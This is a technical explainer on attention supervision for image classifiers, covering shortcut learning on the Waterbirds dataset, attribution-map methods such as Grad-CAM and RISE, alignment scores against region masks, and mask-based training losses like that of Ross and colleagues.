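# Right for the right reasons: using region masks to train and test image classifiers

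## What does it mean for a classifier to be right for the right reasons?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Developers collect pictures whose labels they know and adjust the program's parameters (millions of them, in a modern neural network) until its outputs match those labels. This procedure picks up any regularity that predicts the label, so a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons, by relying on regularities that have nothing to do with the thing the label names.

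The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. Hans answered correctly about 90 percent of the time, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but he got the answers from the questioner's reactions. He could not answer when he could not see a human face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. A standard case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse". A heatmap of the first model's evidence highlighted the horse and rider, but the second model relied mainly on a source tag, text that appeared on horse pictures. The problem did not show up in test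 accuracy because the test photographs had the tag too.

One proposed remedy is attention supervision. Someone labels each picture and also marks the part that matters, and training penalizes the classifier when a heatmap of its evidence extends outside the marked part. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, call this "model guidance" and describe its aim as making models "right for the right reasons". Whether it achieves that depends on what the phrase means, and people use it in several ways.

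### The Waterbirds example

The Waterbirds dataset was deliberately built so that a classifier can use the background, a wrong reason, to predict the label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) took a collection of bird photographs with a pixel-level outline of every bird, cut the birds out and pasted them onto scenes from a separate collection. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, they put 95% of the birds in each class on the matching background and 5% on the other one.

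The water here is a spurious feature because it goes with the label "waterbird" in the training data but does not make a bird a waterbird. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that such features are called "spurious" because they and their link to the label tend to change when real-world data shift. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as "water behind the bird, so waterbird". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

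The outline of the bird gives a region mask, a grid the size of the image with 1 where the relevant object is and 0 elsewhere. What counts as relevant depends on the task, and *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines its mask relative to the prediction task. If the task were to classify scenery, the mask for the same image would have 0 on the bird and 1 elsewhere.

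Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Petryk and colleagues list how many images fall into each:

| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 642 | right |

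A model whose output depends only on the background would predict "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, whatever bird is shown. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The test set has as many landbirds on water as on land, and likewise for waterbirds, so the model would be right on 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of the 5,794 test images, exactly half. It would misclassify every waterbird in a forest.

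That last number is the model's worst-group accuracy. Write $a_g$ for the accuracy on group $g$, where a group is one combination of label and spurious feature. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g,$$

with weights $w_g$ that add up to 1. The choice of weights matters more than it looks. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups in their average test accuracy by their share of the *training* set, and under that convention the background-only model still scores 95% on the test set. Petryk and colleagues weight the four groups equally in what they call per-group accuracy, and there it scores 50%. A reader who meets "average accuracy on Waterbirds" in a paper has to check which one it is.

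Real networks fall between this caricature and a proper bird classifier. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. The average is only 2.3 points higher than that of a model that ignores birds. Training accuracy was even less informative, because the network had fitted the training images of all four groups perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network they stopped training after a single pass through the data came very close to the caricature, with 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% in the worst group.

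The version with the 95% match is now often called Waterbirds-95. Petryk and colleagues also made a harder one, Waterbirds-100, with 3,694 landbirds on land, 1,101 waterbirds on water and no exceptions. Classifying by bird and classifying by background both give 100% accuracy in training, so the training labels don't distinguish between the two rules. Petryk and colleagues also tested the dataset with the same training images and labels, but with the validation and test labels switched from birds to backgrounds. With the groups weighted equally, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 86.8% on backgrounds, compared with 69.8% on birds.

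*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates an earlier result in general form, showing that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. No training method can tell two such models apart using the same labelled images alone. Choosing between them requires information beyond the labels, and a region mask is one possible source.

### A definition with two conditions

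The phrase "right for the right reasons" entered this literature with a definition. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They reserve "right for the right reasons" for a model whose implicit rules, the ones it picked up in training, generalize well and agree with what experts in the field know. (The paper also introduced a way to train for this, by penalizing a model's sensitivity to regions that an annotator has marked as irrelevant.)

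Accurate predictions and sound reasons usually occur together, but a classifier can have the first without the second. Ross and colleagues motivate their work with a model trained on hospital records of pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of readmission. Doctors know that pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma, but the records showed the opposite because hospitals had given those patients better care. The model's rule would contradict expert knowledge yet keep predicting well in any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. It could be lethal if someone used the predictions to decide who gets care.

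Their toy dataset gives a non-medical example, with images of 5 by 5 pixels in two classes. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. A network could learn either rule and be fully accurate on new images of the same kind. Across random restarts, the network learned the corner rule every time. The data don't determine whether that is the right reason, so somebody has to specify which rule they meant.

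A classifier can also rely on good evidence and still make mistakes. Suppose it recognizes waterbirds by white plumage and a long bill. A birdwatcher would accept both as evidence for a gull or a pelican, but the classifier would still have trouble with a black cormorant. Something similar may explain a result in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). When the mix of species within a rare Waterbirds group shifted, most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, even though the group's combination of label and background stayed the same. The experiment does not show which parts of the images those models relied on, so this is only one possible explanation.

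So worst-group accuracy tests the first condition, but only for the shift that the test set contains. A region mask captures a small part of the second condition. It records the expert's knowledge of *where* the evidence should be, but not how to interpret that evidence.

### Label, alignment, faithfulness, reliance

Researchers cannot directly inspect a network's implicit rules, so they rely on what they can measure on an image. Many of these measurements use an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each part of the image by its importance to the model's output. There are several ways to compute these scores, and all of them give estimates.

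This literature often calls the map the model's "attention", which can cause two confusions. A heatmap involves nothing like a human gaze, although *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) was inspired by cognitive science and the role of attention in human perception. The word also names a component of transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and use attention layers to compute how strongly each patch draws on the others. Attention supervision usually does not supervise those layers. For example, *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains both transformers and older networks, and in both cases the "attention" is an attribution map computed from the network's internal features.

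Alignment is how far the map overlaps the mask, and faithfulness is how far the map shows what the prediction depends on. Hundal and colleagues distinguish the two and stress that alignment does not guarantee faithfulness. Reliance is the dependence itself, which can be measured without a map by changing a feature of the image and observing how the output changes. The fourth property is correctness, which is whether the predicted label is right. A prediction can have some of these four properties and lack others, as the following examples of imaginary birds show.

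A model may label a photo of a gull over the ocean "waterbird" while the hottest part of its map lies on the waves. The label is then correct, but alignment is missing. This seems to be common. Petryk and colleagues' ordinary network on Waterbirds-95 had 86.9% accuracy with the groups weighted equally, but the peak of its map fell on the bird in only 60.0% of images.

The next example is a pelican in a bamboo forest. The map covers the pelican neatly, so it is aligned, but the model wrongly answers "landbird". The same thing happens in segmentation, where a model has to outline objects as well as name them. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) adapts Waterbirds to segmentation to study cases in which the region is right but its label changes with the background.

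A picture of a mallard on a lake is more troublesome. The classifier labels it correctly and the map highlights the mallard, but painting out the mallard doesn't change the answer, while replacing the lake with a forest reverses it. The map is aligned but unfaithful, because the prediction relies on the water. This can happen for mundane reasons. *$A^2$* (2026) points out that the bird is mostly in the centre of Waterbirds images, so a map that always highlighted the centre would often overlap the bird. A deeper cause is that each position in a network's later layers combines information from a wide area of the picture, so a hot spot over the bird can carry information about the lake around it. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2025) gives this as a reason why matching explanations to segmentation masks does not guarantee that only the highlighted area contributes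 to the decision.

Now suppose that for a puffin at sea, the map covers the water, and replacing the water reverses the classifier's answer. This map is faithful but not aligned. It is the most useful map so far, because we can see from it that the classifier uses the water as a shortcut. A developer who judged maps by their overlap with the bird would prefer the mallard's map.

The final example is a Western Meadowlark in a forest. The map covers the bird, the prediction depends on the bird, and the model correctly predicts "landbird". This still counts as an error on Waterbirds, because the original release of the dataset mislabels the Western Meadowlark, a grassland songbird, as a waterbird. Some later work reports results on a corrected version.

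Reliance also comes in degrees, which these pictures hide. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images in which a trained model received only part of each picture. With the foreground blanked out, its accuracy on the four groups, in the order of the table above, was 90.6%, 30.3%, 34.5% and 97.3%. A pure background rule would give 100, 0, 0 and 100. With the background blanked out instead, the same model scored 78.1% in its worst group, better than the 70.5% it managed with both parts. It could use the bird, and it let the background interfere. (The foreground came from the segments that the model's own pipeline had kept, so the cut between bird and background is approximate.)

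Papers on mask training report higher worst-group accuracy, heatmaps that have moved onto the object, or outputs that hold steady when the background changes. Before taking any of these results to show that the classifier now has the right reasons, we need to ask whether it establishes that the label is right, that the heatmap falls on the object, that the heatmap is faithful, or that the prediction depends on the object.

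## How is a model's evidence turned into a map and scored against a mask?

Papers on attention supervision compute heatmaps differently and use different criteria for whether a heatmap falls on the object, so the same network can look well aligned in one paper and poorly aligned in another.

Most of these methods start from a class score. A classifier computes a raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ on an image $x$, and the softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A map explains one such score, so whoever makes the map has to choose a class. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) computed maps for several classes on one photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Hundal and colleagues always use the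 map for the true label, so if a network calls a pelican a "landbird", they use the map for "waterbird", which shows the evidence for an answer the network didn't give.

### Gradients at the pixels

For a linear classifier the problem would be easy. Its score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight tells us how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate it with a linear function in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and the input-gradient map shows how large they are:

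$$G_{ij} = \max_r \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijr}}\right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $r$ runs over the red, green and blue colour channels. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used to adjust the parameters in training, gives all the derivatives. The map has one value per pixel, so it is the most detailed in this section, but it is also noisy. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) blur their gradient maps slightly before scoring them.

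A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot, whether up or down, since the formula takes absolute values. The value doesn't measure how much the pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. A bird classifier could behave similarly. If an image has enough white plumage, a little more or less may not change the score, so the gradient on the plumage would be close to zero even if the plumage determined the answer.

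Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with this by collecting gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the chosen class, and $i$ now indexes single pixel values. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. For any input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

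Approximating the integral takes a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per image, and Viviano and colleagues used 200 steps. That is practical for inspecting a finished network but slow during training, when the map has to be recomputed repeatedly. Rao and colleagues avoided this by using a special type of network for which a single backward pass gives the exact integral.

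Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the actual input is $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. A method from economics, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input one half. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. They also argued that certain axioms single out their method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of axioms instead.

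The choice of baseline also affects the map. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the image is black, so a black cormorant on a bright lake could get very little attribution even if the classifier relied heavily on its silhouette.

### Maps from a late layer

Most attention supervision on Waterbirds uses coarser maps, taken from deep inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter in the last such layer produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly some pattern (a wing, say, or a ripple) appears at each position. Zhou and colleagues worked with networks that average each feature map over the grid and then take a weighted sum of the averages. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, $Z$ the number of cells and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class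 $c$. Then

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} L^c_{uv}, \qquad L^c_{uv} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{uv}.$$

The grid $L^c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Deriving it only requires reordering the sums, and it breaks the score down exactly, apart from a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. However, the breakdown is over the cells of a late layer, each of which depends on a wide area of the image, rather than over pixels.

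CAM works only if nothing but averaging and a weighted sum comes after the feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, remove this restriction by replacing the fixed weights with average gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right).$$

The number $\alpha^c_k$ estimates how strongly feature map $k$ as a whole supports class $c$. The ReLU removes cells that count against the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. In networks of the type Zhou and colleagues used, the weighted sum inside the ReLU equals the original CAM, apart from a constant factor.

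Averaging the gradient loses some information. If two cells have identical activations, Grad-CAM gives them identical values, even if the later layers use only one of them.

These maps are small. Selvaraju and colleagues got 14 by 14 grids from the networks they describe, and Zhou and colleagues report a 7 by 7 grid for the GoogLeNet network. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which produces smooth blobs that look more precise than they are.

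Resolution alone may change how well a map fits an object. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, added a new layer and retrained the network. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, they drew a box around the hot area for each of the network's five best guesses. The error rate for locating the object fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the error rate for naming it rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attributed the better localization to the finer grid.

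Vision transformers need one more step because they turn each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates from layer to layer. ViT-B/16, one of the models Hundal and colleagues trained, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. It also has a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and collects information for the final prediction. Hundal and colleagues drop the class token and arrange the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid that matches the positions of their patches. If each token holds 768 numbers, this gives 768 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and the Grad-CAM formula applies as before. The details vary by design, since Swin V2, another transformer they trained, has no class token, and MaxViT, a hybrid, has convolutional stages that already produce grids.

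### Covering parts of the image

Another family of methods hides part of the image and records how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this technique, called occlusion, to find which parts of a scene matter for classification. Viviano and colleagues divide the image into a 15 by 15 grid, set one cell at a time to zero, and record how much the network's raw scores change. The resulting map has 225 values, and its resolution depends on the grid the researcher chose.

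*RISE* (2018) covers many places at once, at random. A program drops cells from a small grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it slightly. It multiplies the picture by this random mask $R$ and records the network's probability $f$ for the chosen class. After many repetitions, pixel $i$ gets the value

$$H_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[R_i]}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot R)\,R_i\big],$$

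where $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over random masks. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is simply the average prediction over the masks that keep pixel $i$, if we ignore the soft edges that the enlargement creates. The method needs no gradients and no access to the network's interior.

Occlusion and RISE can produce quite different maps for the same network. Suppose an image has only two parts, a bird and water. The network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the full image, 0.8 for the water alone and 0.6 for the bird alone. Occlusion, measured by the drop in probability, gives the bird 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the water 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the water looks three times as important. If RISE keeps each part half the time, independently, the bird gets the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75, and the water gets the average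 of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85, so the two look almost equal. RISE gives even a pixel with no influence the network's average prediction over the masked images instead of zero, so raw RISE maps have a high baseline.

Attention supervision needs a map that training can adjust by following gradients, so Rao and colleagues considered only differentiable methods. But a paper can train with one kind of map and illustrate its results with another. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026), an honours thesis on training with automatically generated maps, uses CAMs for training and scoring on Waterbirds but RISE for the heatmaps in its comparison figures, so the figures and the scores are based on different estimates of the evidence.

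### Four ways to score alignment

To compare a map with a mask, researchers first bring them to the same size, by enlarging the map or shrinking the mask. They usually also remove negative values and rescale the map so that its peak is 1. Call the result $H$ and the region mask $M$. Here is a map on a 3 by 3 grid, with the two cells that contain the object in bold:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{1.0} & \mathbf{0.2} & 0.8\\ 0 & 0 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

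The pointing game uses only the map's highest value. If that value lies inside the mask, the image counts as a hit, and the score for a dataset is hits divided by hits plus misses. In this example the peak of 1.0 is on the object, so the map scores a hit.

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a set of cells by applying a threshold $\tau$. It then divides the number of cells that the set shares with the mask by the number of cells in either:

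$$\mathrm{IoU}_\tau = \frac{|B_\tau \cap M|}{|B_\tau \cup M|}, \qquad B_\tau = \{(i,j) : H_{ij} > \tau\}.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the cell with 1.0 and the three cells with 0.8 remain. Only one of these four is on the object. The union is these four cells plus the object's other cell, so the IoU is 1/5.

The share inside the mask needs no threshold. Rao and colleagues call it the energy-based pointing game, or EPG:

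$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}H_{ij}}.$$

The values on the object add up to 1.2 and all nine values add up to 4.0, so the share is 0.30.

Finally, Hundal and colleagues compare the mean value inside the mask with the mean value outside:

$$\mu_{\text{in}} = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}.$$

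Inside, the mean is 1.2/2 = 0.6. Outside, it is 2.8/7 = 0.4. The difference is 0.2 in the object's favour. (They use this difference as a training objective and report IoU when they evaluate alignment.)

So this map gets a perfect score on the pointing game, and its average attribution is higher on the object than off it, even though 70% of its total attribution falls off the object. A paper that reported only the pointing game score would make the network look much better than one that reported only the 70%.

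The scores can also rank two networks in different orders. For the same image and mask, another network's map might have (0.8, 0.8, 1.0) in its top row and zeros everywhere else.

| Score | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| IoU at threshold 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Share inside | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Mean inside / outside | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.14 |

The second map covers the whole object and very little else, but its peak is one cell too far to the right. The pointing game therefore ranks it below the first map, although most people would probably call it better aligned. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed a related weakness in the game, which measures only whether the highlighted spot is correct and not how much of the relevant area the map covers.

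### Thresholds

IoU can fall and then rise as the threshold increases. For the first map, it is 1/3 at a threshold of 0.1, 1/6 at 0.3, 1/5 at 0.5 and 1/2 at 0.9. It falls when the threshold removes the object's weaker cell, then rises as the threshold removes the background cells.

There is no standard threshold. Hundal and colleagues use 0.7 because they found that it kept the important regions and suppressed noise. Rao and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out images. Viviano and colleagues keep as many of the top pixels as the mask contains, so their threshold adapts to the size of the object. On the 3 by 3 grid, their rule would keep the 1.0 and one of the cells with 0.8, for an IoU of 1/3. Researchers who draw boxes around objects have used much lower cutoffs. Zhou and colleagues use 20% of the peak, and Selvaraju and colleagues use 15%. Only values above the cutoff are kept, and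 the object's second cell on the grid is exactly 0.2, so raising the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.2 would remove that cell and lower the IoU from 1/3 to 1/6.

Rescaling also makes every threshold relative to the peak. If the hottest cell's value had been twice as large before rescaling, all other values would be half as large afterwards. Only the peak would then exceed 0.5, and the IoU would rise from 1/5 to 1/2 even though the background evidence had not changed.

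With a high threshold, a map can have a low IoU even when it highlights part of the object. Suppose a pet fills half the picture and the area above the threshold is a small spot on its face, covering 2% of the picture. The whole spot is on the animal, but the IoU is 4%. Hundal and colleagues report that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had an average IoU of 3.7% on a dataset of cats and dogs after ordinary training and 71.2% after mask training. They describe the maps from ordinary training as incomplete or spurious, and an IoU of 3.7% could result from either.

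Some researchers think a classifier needs only part of an object to decide correctly, and I expect most birdwatchers would accept a bird's bill as enough evidence. Hundal and colleagues side with those who think reliable decisions require the whole object. IoU fits that view because it penalizes a map for every part of the object it leaves out.

### Object size

The share inside the mask depends strongly on how much of the picture the object fills. If $a$ is the object's fraction of the image, then

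$$\text{share inside} = \frac{a\,\mu_{\text{in}}}{a\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-a)\,\mu_{\text{out}}}.$$

If the means stay at 0.6 and 0.4, as in the first map, the contrast between object and background is fixed, but the object's share still grows with its size. The share is 7% when the object fills 5% of the image, 60% when it fills half, and 86% when it fills four fifths.

A completely flat map, which contains no information about location, is a useful baseline. Its share inside is exactly $a$, and the difference between its means is zero. In the 3 by 3 example, the object fills 2/9 of the grid, or 22%, so a share of 0.30 is slightly better than flat, which agrees with the small positive difference between the means. In the pointing game, a peak placed at random hits the object with probability $a$, and a peak fixed at the centre would do better on Waterbirds, where the birds are mostly centred.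 A hit rate of 60% is therefore impressive for small birds in random positions but much less so for large, centred ones.

The shape of the mask matters for the same reason. Rao and colleagues use bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than outlines but include some background. If an annotator had drawn a box around the entire top row of the first map, the share inside would rise from 0.30 to 0.50 and the IoU at 0.5 from 1/5 to 2/5, with no change to the network or the map. For images that also had outlines, Rao and colleagues therefore checked how much of the attribution inside the box was on the object itself.

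### Comparing results across papers

Alignment numbers from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same score, with the same kind of map, mask and threshold. Results from similar set-ups can agree closely. Yang reports that the peak of an ordinary network's map fell on the bird in 59.9% of Waterbirds-95 images, and Petryk and colleagues had found 60.0%. Both figures are hit rates, so neither can be compared with an IoU or a share inside. Yang describes the maps with the highest hit rates as the most "faithful", but a hit rate measures alignment rather than faithfulness.

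The choice of score can change which training method ranks best. Rao and colleagues trained networks with several different penalties on the same photographs. A penalty that rewards the share inside the box gave the best trade-off between that share and classification performance. For IoU, the best trade-off generally came from a penalty that pulls the map towards an even value across the whole box. Each penalty did best on the score it most resembles. With only 25 annotated images, mask training raised the share inside the box by up to 23.0 percentage points but IoU by no more than 1.4, so how well attention supervision appears to work with 25 masks also depends on the score.

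Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to scoring maps against boxes. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf the insect was sitting on. Scoring the map against a box around the butterfly counts the highlighted leaf as an alignment error. But the network may have learned to use the leaf as context, in which case the map was correct, or it may have ignored the leaf, in which case the method that drew the map was at fault. One could also argue that a leaf is legitimate evidence for a butterfly and that the mask was too narrow. The alignment score is the same in all three cases, and a good score can be just as ambiguous, as with the mallard on the lake.

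## How does training with a mask work?

Attention supervision turns a comparison between map and mask into a penalty and adds it to the quantity that training already minimizes. In ordinary training that quantity is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. It is 0.11 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 0.69 when $p_y$ is 0.5. With a mask, the loss for one image becomes

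$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}},$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how much the mask counts. Training then proceeds as before, by small changes to the parameters that lower the total. Once training ends, the network classifies new images without any mask. Methods differ mainly in what they put into $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$.

### The 2017 loss

Ross and colleagues start from annotations of what is *irrelevant*. Let $U_i$ be 1 if an annotator has marked pixel value $i$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. (If the annotator marks everything outside the object, $U = 1 - M$.) Their penalty is

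$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i \left(U_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log p_k\right)^2,$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. It takes the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities, keeps only the marked pixels, and adds up the squares. They also include the usual small penalty on the size of the parameters.

The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions but doesn't increase them in relevant ones, because a good model can have small gradients on relevant pixels when the image is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. An image without annotations adds nothing to the penalty, so a developer can train on a mix of annotated and unannotated images. Marking every pixel as irrelevant penalizes sensitivity to the whole image. Researchers had known since the early 1990s that this kind of penalty can improve generalization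 without any knowledge of where the object is.

Another option is to delete the marked pixels. Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty because human annotations may be imprecise, and with a penalty the network can still use a wrongly marked pixel if it improves its predictions enough.

A small example shows how the penalty behaves. Suppose one number $x_o$ describes the bird and another, $x_b$, describes the background. The network computes $z = v x_o + w x_b$ and gives "waterbird" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and "landbird" the probability $1-p$. The annotator has marked $x_b$ as irrelevant. As $z$ increases, $\log p$ changes at the rate $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ changes at the rate $-p$, so their sum changes at the rate $1-2p$. Since $z$ changes with $x_b$ at the rate $w$,

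$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = (1-2p)^2\,w^2.$$

A more obvious choice would be the gradient of the probability itself, which is $p(1-p)w$. With a background weight of $w=2$, the two penalties look like this:

| | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities: $(1-2p)^2w^2$ | 0 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 3.84 |
| Probability: $(p(1-p)w)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |

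A network that uses water as a shortcut will be confident about most of its training images, because the background usually matches the bird. On those images, a penalty on the gradient of the probability would be close to zero, while the log version would be close to its maximum. Ross and colleagues report that the log version worked best in practice.

The penalty is zero at $p=0.5$, however large $w$ is. Training can therefore lower it either by making the network ignore the background or by making the network unsure. In the example, moving from $p=0.9$ to $p=0.5$ raises the cross-entropy by 0.59 and lowers the penalty by 2.56, so with $\lambda=1$ the total falls even though $w$ hasn't changed. Shrinking $w$ and relying on the bird would lower the total further, but only if the network has learned a useful bird feature. With $K$ classes, the raw score of class $k$ enters the gradient with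 the factor $1-Kp_k$. These factors are all zero when the network gives every class the same probability, so the penalty is zero there too. This is consistent with the paper's warning that with too large a $\lambda$ the model does no better than random guessing.

### Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a variant of MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They put a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the patch had brightness $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so its brightness was 180 for every 3 and 80 for every 7. In the test images, the brightness was random.

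The network was small even for 2017, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On ordinary MNIST, it reached 98% accuracy on the training set and 96% on the test set. With the patches, training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. Heatmaps for one misclassified image showed that the patch had caused the network to classify a 7 as a 3. When Ross and colleagues marked the patches as irrelevant and trained again with $\lambda = 1000$, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

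This is fairly good evidence that the network had stopped relying on the patch, because a network that still used it would make mistakes whenever the random brightness matched the wrong digit. But the experiment was about as favourable to the method as possible. The shortcut occupied only 16 of 784 pixels, it never overlapped the digit's mask, and the experimenters knew exactly where it was.

On the toy dataset with two valid rules, marking the corners as irrelevant made the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. The switch was gradual, with the network using a mixture of both rules over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of annotated images.

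The paper also describes a version of the method for cases where nobody knows the shortcut. It trains a model, marks the pixels where that model's gradients are largest, and trains another model with a penalty on large gradients at those pixels. After one round of this on Decoy MNIST, test accuracy was back at the baseline. By the last round, some models had started to use the patches again. The procedure produces a set of models that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert still has to pick one.

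### Penalties on a rescaled map

GradMask, which Viviano and colleagues compare with the 2017 loss, penalizes the gradient of the *difference* between the two raw scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \left\lVert (1-M)\odot\frac{\partial\,|S_0 - S_1|}{\partial x}\right\rVert_2.$$

In the bird example, the difference between the scores is $z$, so the penalty is $|w|$, or 2, at any level of confidence (except exactly $p=0.5$, where the absolute value has a kink). Becoming less confident therefore no longer lowers the penalty. The drawback is that GradMask works only for two classes.

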